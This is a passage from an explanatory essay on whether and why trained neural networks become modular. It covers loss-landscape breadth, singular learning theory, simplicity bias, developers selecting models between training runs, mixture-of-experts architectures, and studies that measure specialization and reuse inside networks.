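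This formula supplies the step missing from Wentworth's argument. Suppose a network outputs the full sum f(a) + g(b), trains on the 80 pairs and has two separate halves of 100 parameters each. Whatever values those parameters take, the output is a function of a plus a function of b, and 19 numbers are enough to specify its outputs on all 80 pairs. At most 19 directions are therefore stiff, and at least 181 are flat. In an entangled network with 200 parameters, changes might affect all 80 outputs independently. It would then have 80 stiff directions and only 120 flat ones.

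This comparison assumes that the halves can't be connected. In an ordinary network, the cross-connections are parameters too, and a modular solution keeps them at zero. Suppose we add 100 of them. Moving one away from zero will usually make the output depend on a and b jointly, which raises the loss, so the modular solution can have as many as 80 stiff directions too. The argument for modules works only if the freedom to vary the parameters inside them outweighs the need to keep the connections between them close to zero.

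Modules have one advantage in this comparison. Two changes that are harmless separately may be harmful together, but this can't happen if they are in different modules and each leaves its own module's output unchanged. Suppose two parameters, x and y, can each vary between −1 and 1 while the other is zero without raising the loss. If they are in separate modules whose outputs they leave unchanged, they can also vary together without raising it. If they interact so that the loss is x²y², only about 0.8 percent of the combinations keep the loss below one millionth.

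*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) gives a heuristic argument that modular networks are likely to be more degenerate, meaning that more parameter settings give the same function. It also uses this argument to develop a way of finding modules. Modular solutions are plausibly often broader, but this hasn't been proven and may not hold for every network.

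### Volume in Bayesian learning

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how much such freedom should matter to an ideal Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability for every parameter setting and updates it with each example. Around a given solution, let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings with loss within ε of the minimum. For small ε, this volume usually shrinks roughly in proportion to ε<sup>λ</sup>, where λ is the learning coefficient (not the penalty strength, as earlier). A broader minimum has a lower λ. In the simplest case, where each direction is either completely flat or curved like a parabola, λ is half the number of curved directions.

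After n examples with average loss L, the learner multiplies the starting probability of a setting by e<sup>−nL</sup>. Around a solution, most of the remaining probability lies where the loss is within about 1/n of the minimum, and the volume of that region is proportional to n<sup>−λ</sup>. Ignoring constants, the total probability around the solution is therefore e<sup>−nL</sup>n<sup>−λ</sup>, and the learner favours the solution with the lowest value of

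$$nL+\lambda\log n$$

Suppose a modular solution has 19 stiff directions and an entangled one has 23, so their values of λ are 9.5 and 11.5. If both have the same loss after 10,000 examples, the modular solution is more probable by a factor of 10,000², or 100 million. But the entangled solution would be equally probable if its loss were lower by 2 × log(10,000)/10,000, or about 0.0018 per example. With 100,000 examples, a difference of about 0.0002 would be enough, so breadth matters less relative to loss as the amount of data grows.

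The number of stiff directions doesn't always determine λ. A reply to *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* gives the example of a single parameter w with loss w<sup>2k</sup>, for which λ is 1/(2k). Both w⁴ and w⁶ have zero curvature at the minimum, but w⁶ has a broader minimum, and its λ is 1/6 rather than 1/4.

The amount of data also affects which directions look flat. Bushnaq and colleagues discuss losses such as 0.01w² + w⁴. The two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where each is 0.0001. At much higher losses, the fourth power dominates and λ is effectively 1/4, but at much lower ones the square dominates and λ is 1/2. This minimum is therefore effectively broader for a learner with far fewer than 10,000 examples than for a learner with far more.

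Volume can also distinguish between two ways of computing the same function, which the simplicity bound can't do. Murfet and Troiani (2025) show this in *Programs as Singularities* for Turing machines, simple abstract computers that follow a table of rules. They allow random errors when the machine reads its own code and calculate how often an error in each part of the code changes the answer. Two programs that give the same answers without errors can differ in how sensitive they are to errors, so a Bayesian learner can prefer one of them.

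When a program uses separate routes for different inputs, errors on one route don't interact with errors on another, which gives such programs a recognizable pattern. But this alone doesn't make a program more probable, for the same reason that Wentworth's curvature argument fails. Murfet and Troiani also show that error correction puts an upper limit on λ, since a program that corrects its own errors tolerates more changes. A preference for volume may therefore favour backup copies as well as modules, much as dropout does.

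### Why gradient descent may behave differently

A Bayesian learner takes every region of parameter space into account, whether or not training can reach it. Gradient descent starts at one point, follows the slope and stops after a limited number of steps, so it can find a narrow solution near the usual starting points more often than a broad one far away. With enough noise and time, training might move between solutions and spend more time in the broader ones, but real training runs may stop long before that.

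The starting weights can matter a great deal. Saxe and colleagues' networks handled untrained routes only when those weights were small. The formula nL + λ log n has no term for the starting weights or the step size, so it can't explain that difference.

According to the reply to *Why I stopped being into basin broadness*, the Bayesian quantities are still highly relevant to real training even though real training isn't Bayesian. The agreement that Valle Pérez and colleagues found in their small network gives this some support, but it concerned which function the networks computed, not whether they computed it in separate parts.

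### Simple shortcuts

Even a strong preference for simple functions may produce a network that fails on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose training on the two-digit task includes only pairs of equal digits. The network can then ignore b and store one answer for each value of a. This solution fits the training data perfectly and is simpler than the factored one because it stores 10 values instead of 20, but it will usually be wrong when the digits differ.

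Shortcut learning is relying on something that predicts the answer in training but not elsewhere. BERT did this when it answered "yes" to any two sentences that contained the same words. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites experiments with artificial data in which too strong a simplicity bias contributed to poor out-of-distribution performance and made networks easier to fool with deliberately altered inputs.

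More data can favor the factored rule if the shortcut sometimes fails in training. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest two-part message, in which one part describes the rule and the other corrects its errors. We can apply this to the two digits by adding unequal pairs to the training data, so that the shortcut is right on 95 percent of examples. Describing the factored rule takes ten more digits than describing the shortcut, or about 33 bits. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes about 0.45 bits per example. The shortcut therefore gives the shorter message up to about 75 examples, after which the factored rule does.

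Marty and colleagues predict that networks will move from simple shortcuts to more complex features in this way as the data grow. In their tests on partly artificial data, networks went through the same sequence of solutions as an ideal compressor. But if the shortcut never fails in training, there are no errors to correct, so the shortcut gives the shorter message however many examples we add.

### Simple functions without separate parts

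Simplicity can also favor sharing over separate modules when two jobs are alike. If f and g are the same function, a network can store ten values and use them for both digits. This helps with missing pairs, because every example provides information about the same ten values. It doesn't help if g later changes while f stays the same, because correcting the shared values for one digit makes them wrong for the other.

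Even when f and g are different, a network can compute the simple function f(a) + g(b) with hidden units that each mix f(a) and g(b). If two hidden units pass on their values unchanged, they can hold any two independent mixtures, as long as the next layer undoes the mixing. Four coefficients describe the mixtures, and two of them must be exactly zero for f(a) and g(b) to be in separate units. The modular solutions are therefore a small part of a large flat region in which almost all solutions are mixed.

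In this case, a preference for volume favours mixing. This does not hold for units that cut off negative values, because mixing their activities generally changes the function. So breadth, like the penalties discussed earlier, can favour or discourage separate units, depending on their type.

### Simplicity bias in large models

Recent research on larger models has mostly studied which features they use, rather than whether their computation has separate parts. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) argues that language models have a simplicity bias too. A model can often lower its loss by predicting the next word from a familiar phrase, the topic or the style, without learning the deeper meaning. The paper proposes training a small model briefly to find the examples that lack such easy features, then repeating or rephrasing those examples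 in the main model's training data. This method changes the training distribution instead of relying on the model's simplicity bias to find the better features.

It is uncertain whether larger models have a stronger simplicity bias. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), a paper on large forecasting models, suggests that greater size seems to add a simplicity bias that helps prevent overfitting. This suggestion is part of a discussion of earlier work, not an experimental result. Valle Pérez and colleagues, by contrast, expected the number of parameters to make little difference to the bias once a network can express nearly all the relevant functions.

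Simplicity bias is difficult to measure. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* notes that earlier measures had mainly been applied to simple networks, and that differences between large vision models can be subtle. It develops a new measure and compares the bias of CLIP models, which learn to match images with text, with their performance on ordinary and out-of-distribution images. This comparison can show whether simplicity bias correlates with robustness, but testing for modules would also require disabling parts of the models.

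### When simplicity helps on unfamiliar inputs

When unfamiliar inputs are built from the same parts as the training data, this shared structure can make a solution both simple and successful on those inputs. If every answer in the two-digit task is f(a) + g(b), this rule makes the training answers easy to describe and also determines the answers to the missing pairs. A network biased toward short descriptions will get the missing pair (3, 7) right, provided that the training pairs vary enough to rule out even simpler shortcuts. If the missing pairs follow a different rule, the same bias leads to errors on them.

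In this case, success depends on which function the network computes, not on how it computes it. So if modular networks tend to do better on unfamiliar inputs, the reason may be that they tend to compute simpler functions. An entangled network that computed the same function would do equally well.

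## Selection by developers between training runs

Gradient steps can't respond to a network's results on unfamiliar inputs, but developers can. They test trained networks on new tasks, and the results affect which network they keep and how they train the next one. The process has four steps:

1. The developer chooses an architecture, training data, penalties, a learning rate and a seed.
2. Gradient training runs with these settings and responds only to the training examples.
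3. The developer tests the trained network, and often checkpoints (copies saved during training), on tasks unlike the training data.
4. The developer keeps the network with the best results, or uses the results to choose settings for the next round.

The invariance proof doesn't cover this loop as a whole, because the correct answers to the test questions affect the outcome. The loop selects directly for whatever the developer measures, which usually also includes ordinary accuracy, speed and cost. If modular networks do better on the unfamiliar tasks, the developer will tend to keep them without inspecting their structure, but is just as likely to keep an entangled network with the same scores.

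### How much a choice among N runs can convey

Choosing one of N runs conveys at most log₂ N bits, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, analysed choices of this kind. If A stands for the correct test answers and k for the number of the chosen run, then for a given set of trained networks

$$I(A;k)\;\le\;H(k)\;\le\;\log_2 N$$

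The left side is the information the choice carries about the answers. H(k) is the entropy of the choice, which is highest when every run is equally likely to be chosen. With 64 runs, the limit is 6 bits.

In the two-digit task with single-digit answers, the 20 missing answers amount to about 66 bits and the 80 training answers to about 266. Six bits aren't enough to identify the right function among the 10<sup>20</sup> that fit the training data, so most of the information needed has to come from the training data and the inductive bias.

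The same limit applies to any trait. If a share q of ordinary runs produces networks with the trait, the best of N runs has it with probability at most Nq. For example, if one run in a thousand produces the factored function, 64 runs include at least one such network only about 6 percent of the time. A developer would need hundreds of runs to have a good chance of finding one.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves a tighter limit for a language model that generates n answers and keeps the best. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how far this shifts the distribution of answers, is at most

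$$\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The same calculation works for independent training runs. For n = 64 it gives 3.17 nats, or about 4.6 bits. If each round of runs builds on the results of the last, the bits can add up, so ten rounds of 64 runs could convey up to 60 bits.

### Choices that affect every later run

Choosing between two architectures conveys at most one bit, but it can change the outcome of every later run. Suppose a developer compares a lookup table with a network that can only compute sums of the form f(a) + g(b), and the network does better on a test of a few missing pairs. After training on the 80 pairs, the network gets all 20 missing pairs right. The test supplied only one bit, and the rest of the information came from the training answers and from whoever thought of trying sums.

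So the log₂ N limit restricts how much the test results contribute, but not how much the choice changes the networks. If half of the designs under consideration lead to modular networks, a single comparison may be enough to choose one, but testing can't help if none of them do.

The choice of training data can have the same kind of effect, as it did in the grammar experiments by Qin and colleagues. If developers' tests have made networks more modular, they probably did so through choices like these, because a new architecture or data mixture affects all the networks that follow, while picking the best seed improves only one.

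### When a test stops being outside the process

Once a developer uses a test to choose between networks, the test becomes part of the selection process. If it includes the missing pair (3, 7), that pair is still out of distribution for gradient training, but success on it is weaker evidence of how the network would handle other unfamiliar inputs.

The winning score also tends to be too high. Russo and Zou show that the average excess is at most

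$$\sigma\sqrt{2I}$$

where σ measures how much chance moves each score and I is the information in the choice, now using natural logarithms. Suppose 64 networks would all get 70 percent of some type of question right, and the developer tests them on the same 1,000 questions. Here σ is about 1.54 points and I is at most ln 64, so the winner's score may overstate its accuracy by up to 4.4 points on average, even though it is no better than the others.

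A fresh set of questions removes this bias, because the choice didn't depend on them. But public benchmarks are hard to keep fresh. A developer who adopts a popular architecture may be relying on choices that earlier teams made using the same benchmark.

### Choosing models for new domains

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much the way of choosing a model matters. Their networks learned to classify images from several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons. They then had to classify images from a domain that was absent from training, such as sketches. For each training method and test domain, the researchers tried 20 random settings and chose among them in three ways. The table gives the resulting accuracy on the test domains, in percent:

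| Basis for the choice | Ordinary training, seven datasets | Ordinary training, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Held-out images from the test domain | 68.9 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

IRM is a training method for learning features whose best final classifier is the same in every domain. In the coloured digits, one of the seven datasets, the relation between image and label changes from one domain to another.

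Choosing among 20 settings conveys at most 4.3 bits about the test domain. This added about two points on average for ordinary training, mostly from two of the seven datasets, and 18 points for IRM on the coloured digits. A few bits can therefore matter a lot when the candidates perform very differently on the new domain. The training method made less difference. Under each way of choosing, none of eight alternative methods, most of them designed for new domains, beat ordinary training by more than one point on average.

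Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not consider selection on the test domain a valid way to compare methods. *Moment Alignment* (2025) argues that it is still more realistic, because people are unlikely to deploy a model without trying it on at least a little data from where they will use it. That seems right as a description of practice, and it means that the developers' loop often includes results from outside the training distribution.

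More recent studies have looked for ways to choose well without data from the test domain. No such method can always succeed, because if two checkpoints disagree about one input, a domain consisting only of that input could favour either, depending on the correct answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*. It is in effect the invariance proof applied to checkpoint selection.

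They also tested a practical rule that picks, among checkpoints with nearly the best accuracy on the training domains, the one whose predicted probabilities are most reliable there. Across 360 runs with 51 checkpoints each, this made the probabilities somewhat more reliable on new domains. Accuracy rose by only 0.21 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.06 to 0.50.

Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, took more care to keep the final test separate. He used two datasets to develop a rule for choosing among 64 settings, and fixed the rule before training anything on two other datasets. The rule shortlists the 16 settings with the best ordinary validation scores, then picks the one with the highest and most consistent accuracy on training domains left out in turn.

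On 14 new test domains, the rule beat ordinary validation by an average of 0.1 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 1.0, but did worse on nine. The settings it picked had better consistency scores on the training domains in all 14 cases. In 11 of the 14, whether the rule's choice beat the ordinary one depended on the training seed. So a test designed to resemble a new domain may be a poor substitute for results from that domain.

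None of these studies measured whether the chosen networks were modular.

### A modular architecture without specialized modules

A developer can choose a modular architecture directly, but training may still fail to give its modules separate jobs. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this on artificial tasks with known rules. In the simplest version, each example contains two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that names one of R rules. The correct answer is

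$$y=\alpha_c x_1+\beta_c x_2$$

so each rule combines the two numbers with different weights. Other versions of the task suited attention networks and recurrent networks. The number of rules ranged from 2 to 32.

The researchers compared four designs, about 20,000 trained models in all. One was a single large network. The other three had one module per rule and added up the modules' outputs, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. They differed in what set the activations:

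- In the standard modular design, the modules learned them from the numbers and the rule label together.
- In a restricted design, a separate part of the network learned them from the rule label alone.
- In the perfectly specialized design, the researchers assigned each rule its own module.

Collapse means that some modules do little or nothing. If p<sub>m</sub> is module m's average share of the activation, one measure of collapse is

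$$C=\frac{R}{R-1}\sum_{m=1}^{R}\max\left(0,\;\frac1R-p_m\right)$$

To measure specialization, the researchers calculated how much the active module reveals about the rule. The score is

$$S=1-\frac{I(m;r)}{\log R}$$

where I(m; r) is the information that module m carries about rule r. It is 0 when every rule has its own module and 1 when the choice of module reveals nothing about the rule.

Suppose four rules are equally common. If two modules handle one rule each, a third handles the other two, and the fourth is never active, then C is 1/3 and S is 0.25. If all four modules instead contribute equally to every rule, C is 0 but S is 1, because every module is used but none is specialized.

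The perfectly specialized design did best in 61 percent of the comparisons, and the standard modular design in only 7 percent. The standard modular design beat the single network in 60 percent of direct comparisons, often by a small margin. Collapse and poor specialization both worsened as the number of rules grew, which is also when specialization helped most. With only a few rules, the single network often did as well or better.

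Perfect specialization improved results on new examples from the training distribution as well as on out-of-distribution ones. Every training step used fresh examples, so specialization would have lowered the training loss, but gradient training still didn't produce it. A developer who tests on unfamiliar data can favour specialized networks only if some runs produce them. The unfamiliar data in this experiment differed only modestly from the training data, with more widely spread numbers or sequences of a different length, so the results provide little evidence about new combinations of parts.

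### Why developers use mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models are the clearest case of large language models with built-in modules. Recent papers mostly give a reason for adopting them other than performance on unfamiliar tasks, so developers do not seem to have selected this modular design for its out-of-distribution benefit.

*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey, calls the mixture-of-experts design the main way production systems separate a model's capacity from the computation needed to run it. Each token (a word or piece of a word) activates only a few experts, so a large model uses only some of its parameters at a time. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), about NVIDIA's training software, lists three advantages: more capacity, less computation per token, and experts that can specialize in different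 inputs. It does not list better performance on unfamiliar tasks.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses 49 billion of them, about 3 percent, for each token. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the mixture-of-experts design of its previous model with small changes, and presents the new series mainly as a way to process very long texts efficiently. In the first few layers, a fixed formula assigns each token to experts based on the token's identification number, which suggests that the purpose was not to give each expert a recognizable subject.

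DeepSeek also trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained one model to imitate them all. It used the specialists to develop abilities but did not keep them as separate parts of the final product.

*Training Communication-Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Layer Re-Configuration* (Sun and Waleffe, 2026) gives an example of developers selecting between expert layouts. The paper compares models that concentrate their experts in a few layers with models that spread them throughout. At the largest size, 31.5 billion parameters, the concentrated layout took 33.3 percent fewer GPU-hours, matched the other layout's loss on held-out text, and scored higher on average on downstream tasks.

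Some of those later tasks may have been unlike the training text, so out-of-distribution results can still affect which designs developers choose, perhaps mainly by ruling out designs that use little computation but perform badly. Developers may also have reasons they don't publish. But on this evidence, the main reason they state is to reduce computation. In Sober's terms, there has been selection *of* modular architectures and selection *for* using less computation. This resembles the effect of a penalty on connections inside a single network, except that the developer has already set the boundaries between the modules.

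Some researchers propose experts as a way to handle unfamiliar data. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) tests such a method on Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark, choosing checkpoints only by their accuracy on the training domains. If developers adopted a method like this because of its benchmark results, they would be selecting a modular architecture for out-of-distribution success.

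Others want modules for practical reasons. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model so that people could save memory by running only the experts they need for one field. They made all the tokens in a document share a limited pool of experts during training. With standard training, performance drops sharply when only one field's experts are kept.

With all its experts in place, EMO scored slightly lower than an otherwise identical standard model on four of five groups of tests and slightly higher on the fifth. A developer who compared only these scores would probably keep the standard model, but one short of memory would have a reason to choose EMO.

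## How decomposable trained networks are, and how far that can be predicted

A developer who wants to run or repair only part of a model needs the model to be decomposable, which means that someone can identify its parts, understand them and change them separately. A trained network may come close to this in some respects and not in others, so it helps to keep three properties apart:

- The network's function factors into simpler functions, as f(a) + g(b) does.
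- Its parts specialize, so that different parts do different jobs.
- People can remove or edit one part, and the others still work.

A network can have the first property without the second. If one hidden unit holds 2f(a) − g(b) and another holds 2g(b) − f(a), their sum is the factored function f(a) + g(b), but neither unit specializes in one digit. A network can also have the second property without the third. Suppose one unit holds f(a) + 100 and another holds g(b) − 100. Each responds to only one digit and their sum is right, but removing the second unit to use f alone gives answers that are 100 too high. Training never corrects this offset because both units are always present during training, so the offset cancels in their sum.

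### Clusters in the wiring

Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020), in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, asked whether ordinary training produces clusters of connections. They trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 units to classify small images, then pruned them by gradually removing 90 percent of the weights. An algorithm divided each network's units into four groups, X₁ to X₄, and the researchers scored the division by

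$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{4}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here W(X<sub>i</sub>, X̄<sub>i</sub>) is the total strength of the connections that leave group i, and vol(X<sub>i</sub>) adds up the strengths of all the connections at each of its units. Each term is therefore the share of a group's connection strength that leads outside it, and a low n-cut means a modular network. For comparison, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times and scored the shuffled networks in the same way. They trained ten networks for each row of this table:

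| Images | Dropout | Average n-cut | Average after shuffling | Networks below all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| Handwritten digits | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| Small photographs | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| Small photographs | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

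The effect is often statistically clear but small. If k groups have equal volumes, the modularity score Q equals 1 − (n-cut + 1)/k. An n-cut of 2.00 then corresponds to a Q of 0.25. The lowest average n-cut in the table corresponds to a Q of about 0.32, barely above the rule-of-thumb threshold of 0.3. Untrained networks had n-cuts between 2.3 and 2.45, or a Q of about 0.18 to 0.14. Filan and colleagues describe the trained networks as "still rather monolithic".

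Their control experiments cast doubt on whether these clusters had separate functions. They trained some networks to memorize 3,000 images of random dots with random labels, a task with no parts to separate. After pruning, these networks had an average n-cut of 1.88, the same as the networks trained on clothing images without dropout, and each of the ten had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled versions. Before pruning, they were no more clustered than untrained networks. So fitting data and then pruning can produce clusters even when a network only has to memorize labels.

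Filan has since said that when his team repeated the experiments with a different measure of modularity, they found no more than chance would produce. So the clusters may depend as much on the measure as on the networks.

### Do networks reuse their parts?

A more direct test is to find the weights that a subtask needs. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, froze a trained network's weights and trained a mask that keeps or deletes each one. They trained the mask to preserve performance on one subtask, with a penalty that pushes it to delete every weight the subtask doesn't need. The surviving weights are the part responsible for the subtask. Inverting the mask deletes that part and keeps the rest.

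Csordás and colleagues used this method to test whether networks use different weights for different jobs and reuse the same weights when a job comes up again. Networks that learned both to add and to multiply specialized to some extent, mainly in their hidden layers. To test reuse, they gave networks four numbers and asked for both a + b and c + d. The networks could handle one pair at a time, so they could have used the same weights for both sums.

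The networks learned addition twice instead. When the researchers deleted the weights that a feedforward network needed for a + b, its accuracy fell from 100 to 20 percent on that sum but was still 94 percent on c + d. In LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, accuracy after the deletion was 2 percent on a + b and 100 percent on c + d.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing is the obstacle to reuse. To reuse an adder, a network has to bring numbers from different inputs to it in the same form and send the results to different outputs, using only ordinary weights. In Saxe and colleagues' experiments, where shared pathways learned fastest, the researchers built in the routing. Driscoll and colleagues' networks did learn to share motifs, but their tasks used largely the same inputs and outputs, so the networks needed little rerouting.

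Spare capacity also reduced reuse. In another experiment, a network learned a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled. The network could have reused its later layers and learned only a new first layer to undo each scrambling. But it shared few weights between tasks until it ran out of free ones.

The same method can show whether a network has stored combinations separately. SCAN tests networks on translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, here "JUMP JUMP". Csordás and colleagues trained networks on all kinds of commands, then trained masks on subsets that left out some combinations, such as "jump" with other words. The subsets still illustrated all the rules, so a network made of reusable rules should have kept everything it needed. But the masked networks did much worse on the missing combinations. In an LSTM, the mask deleted almost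 half of the output weights for "jump".

The intact networks had learned all these commands, so their accuracy did not reveal that they treated some combinations as special cases. However, the test may exaggerate the problem, because masking can isolate a simpler route through the network than the one the intact network uses.

*Position* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2026), a paper about generating network weights directly, cites this work as evidence that modern networks decompose into sub-circuits for reusable functions. The cited work supports only part of that claim, because its networks had sub-circuits for different functions but mostly failed to reuse them.

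In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) applied masks to networks trained on tasks that combine two judgments. In one task, the network was given four pictures, each showing two shapes, and had to find the picture that broke a rule such as "one shape is inside the other and touches it". For each judgment, the researchers looked for a subnetwork that could make that judgment but not the other. They then deleted the subnetwork and checked whether the remaining network got worse mainly at that judgment.

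They found this pattern in several image networks and in a small version of BERT, but not for every judgment. With a rule about contact and the number of shapes, the network judged contact in a small, separate part of itself, while its judgment of number was more spread out. Three of the results, including the one for number, did not differ significantly from those for networks with random weights. The comparison with random weights is needed because a search over masks can find an apparent module even in an untrained network.

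Lepori and colleagues trained these networks without dropout or weight decay, so neither can explain the separation. Pretraining made the separation more consistent in the language network but not in the image networks. Lepori and colleagues leave open whether networks with separate parts do better on new combinations.

There is also some evidence of reuse in language models. A circuit is the smallest part of a model's computation that reproduces its behaviour on a task. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank compared circuits for related sequence-editing tasks. They combined circuits into subnetworks that accounted for the model's behaviour on tasks the original circuits didn't cover.

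### Does modularity predict success on new combinations?

In *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi tested the link that Lepori and colleagues left open. Their Compositional Modularity Index measures how consistently a network's internal activity responds when one component of the input changes. In the two-digit task, for example, it would measure whether changing a from 3 to 5 has the same effect inside the network for every value of b. They estimated the index by activation patching, which means copying some of the network's activity from a run on one input into a run on another and observing the effect.

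They compared a standard transformer with three variants, one of them modular by design, on SCAN and on COGS, a test of interpreting sentences. The index had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs. They also proved a bound. If the index on the training data is at least M₀, then

$$\text{gap on new combinations}\;\le\;\text{ordinary gap}+O(1-M_0)+\text{statistical terms}$$

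A gap is the drop in performance from training data to new data, and the ordinary gap is the drop on fresh examples from the training distribution. O(1 − M₀) means some constant times 1 − M₀, so the usefulness of the bound depends on the constant. If the constant were 5, an index of 0.8 would allow a gap of 1, which is complete failure.

Neither the network nor its index depends on the correct answers to new combinations, so the bound can hold only if those combinations follow the same rule as the training data.

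The correlation is strong, but it doesn't show that modularity causes higher accuracy. Four architectures on two benchmarks give eight pairs of results, and a correlation of 0.94 among eight points has a p-value of about 0.0005. The reported p-value, below one in a million, would require at least 14 points, so the analysis presumably includes several runs or checkpoints of each architecture. These extra points add little evidence about why one architecture does better than another. The four designs may differ in many ways besides modularity, and any of these could raise both the index and the accuracy.

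A high index may not require separate parts either. When a changes, hidden units that hold 2f(a) − g(b) and 2g(b) − f(a) shift by amounts that don't depend on b, so their response is perfectly consistent even though neither specializes. The index therefore seems to measure whether the computation is factored. Good performance on new combinations is much less surprising in networks with factored computations than in networks with separate parts.

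To show that a higher index causes higher accuracy, a researcher would have to raise the index directly and check whether accuracy rises. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) proposes a related measure of how far a model's internal states depart from the way expressions combine. As the title indicates, the paper presents this measure as a way to improve generalization as well as predict it.

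Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues come closer to the necessary test in *The Spurious Composition Problem*. They measure how much information the representation of one component carries about the components that appear with it, and modify training to reduce that information. They report that accuracy on new combinations was 30 to 46 percentage points higher than with the strongest alternative. This is evidence that the form of the representation matters, but not that separate parts do. The team includes both inventors of the index, so a replication by other researchers would be valuable.

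The same paper claims to prove that standard training on realistic data always leaves some leakage. The leakage must sometimes do little harm, because Redhardt and colleagues' plain networks did well on withheld tasks without any such modification.

The patterns that Li and colleagues observed inside their networks can be useful predictors without identifying a cause. Separating factors inside a network also doesn't reliably produce the out-of-distribution benefit. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes the evidence as mixed, since many models that generate images or other data fail to combine familiar factors in new ways.

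### Specialists that depend on each other

The example of f(a) + 100 and g(b) − 100 has a close parallel in image classifiers. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided a layer of 512 units into four groups. For each image, only the most active group stays on, and the others output zero. Training minimizes

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\left[\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}H\big(q(x_i)\big)-H(\bar q)\right]$$

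Here q(x<sub>i</sub>) is the activity levels of the four groups on image i, converted to probabilities, q̄ is the average of these probabilities over the B images in a batch, and H is entropy, which is highest when all four probabilities are equal. The first term in brackets favours activity concentrated in one group for each image, and the second favours using all the groups equally often. Neither term uses the class labels.

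The researchers then measured how much information the winning group gives about an image's class. With four groups, the maximum is ln 4, or about 1.39.

| Training method | Accuracy (percent) | Information about class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8 | 0.036 |
| Penalty that clusters the weights | 57.7 | 0.049 |
| Sparse competition | 57.8 | 0.649 |

The weight penalty, which encourages connections to stay inside the groups, made the groups barely more specialized. Competition made them much more specialized but lowered accuracy by about one point.

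In a control experiment, Rossigneux and Haroun kept the extra terms in the loss but left all four groups on during training. The groups still specialized in recognizable classes. But accuracy fell when only the winning group was left on at test time, because each group had come to depend on the others.

The reverse also happened in one run with sparse competition, where the network scored 58.1 percent with one group on and 53.5 percent with all four. With the method applied to two layers at once, the scores were 59.4 and 36.2 percent. So parts that work well alone may work badly together if training never combines them.

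The study also shows why a damage test needs an ordinary network for comparison. Disabling one group in the competitive network lowered accuracy by 22.4 points on the classes that mainly used it and by 11.4 points on the others, a difference of 11.0. Disabling arbitrary quarters of the same layer in an ordinary network gave nearly the same difference, 10.6. The result was clearer in the next layer, where the difference was 18.2 points in the competitive network and 6.8 in the ordinary one.

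Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast in much larger networks, between EMO and a standard mixture-of-experts model. The two models had the same architecture, with 14 billion parameters and 128 experts in each expert layer, and were trained on the same trillion tokens. When the researchers kept only the most relevant quarter of the experts for each field, the standard model lost about 10 points of accuracy and EMO lost about 1. With an eighth of the experts, the standard model lost about 15 points and EMO about 3.

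The standard model's experts specialized in things like prepositions and punctuation. Text in every field uses these, so text on a single subject still needed most of the experts. EMO's experts specialized in subjects because each document had a shared pool of them. The pool size had to vary randomly during training, because a model trained with one pool size did poorly with others.

In both studies, parts worked alone only when training had used them alone. Such training selects directly for parts that work alone, because the loss depends on how well a few groups or experts perform without the rest.

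### Specialization in large language models

Researchers disagree about whether experts in standard mixture-of-experts models specialize in subjects. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) distinguishes two possible meanings of specialization. An expert can specialize in its input, if the model sends it an unusual selection of tokens, or in its output, if it makes particular kinds of token more likely. An expert for a broad subject should do both. But measuring either one doesn't show how removing the expert would affect the rest of the model.

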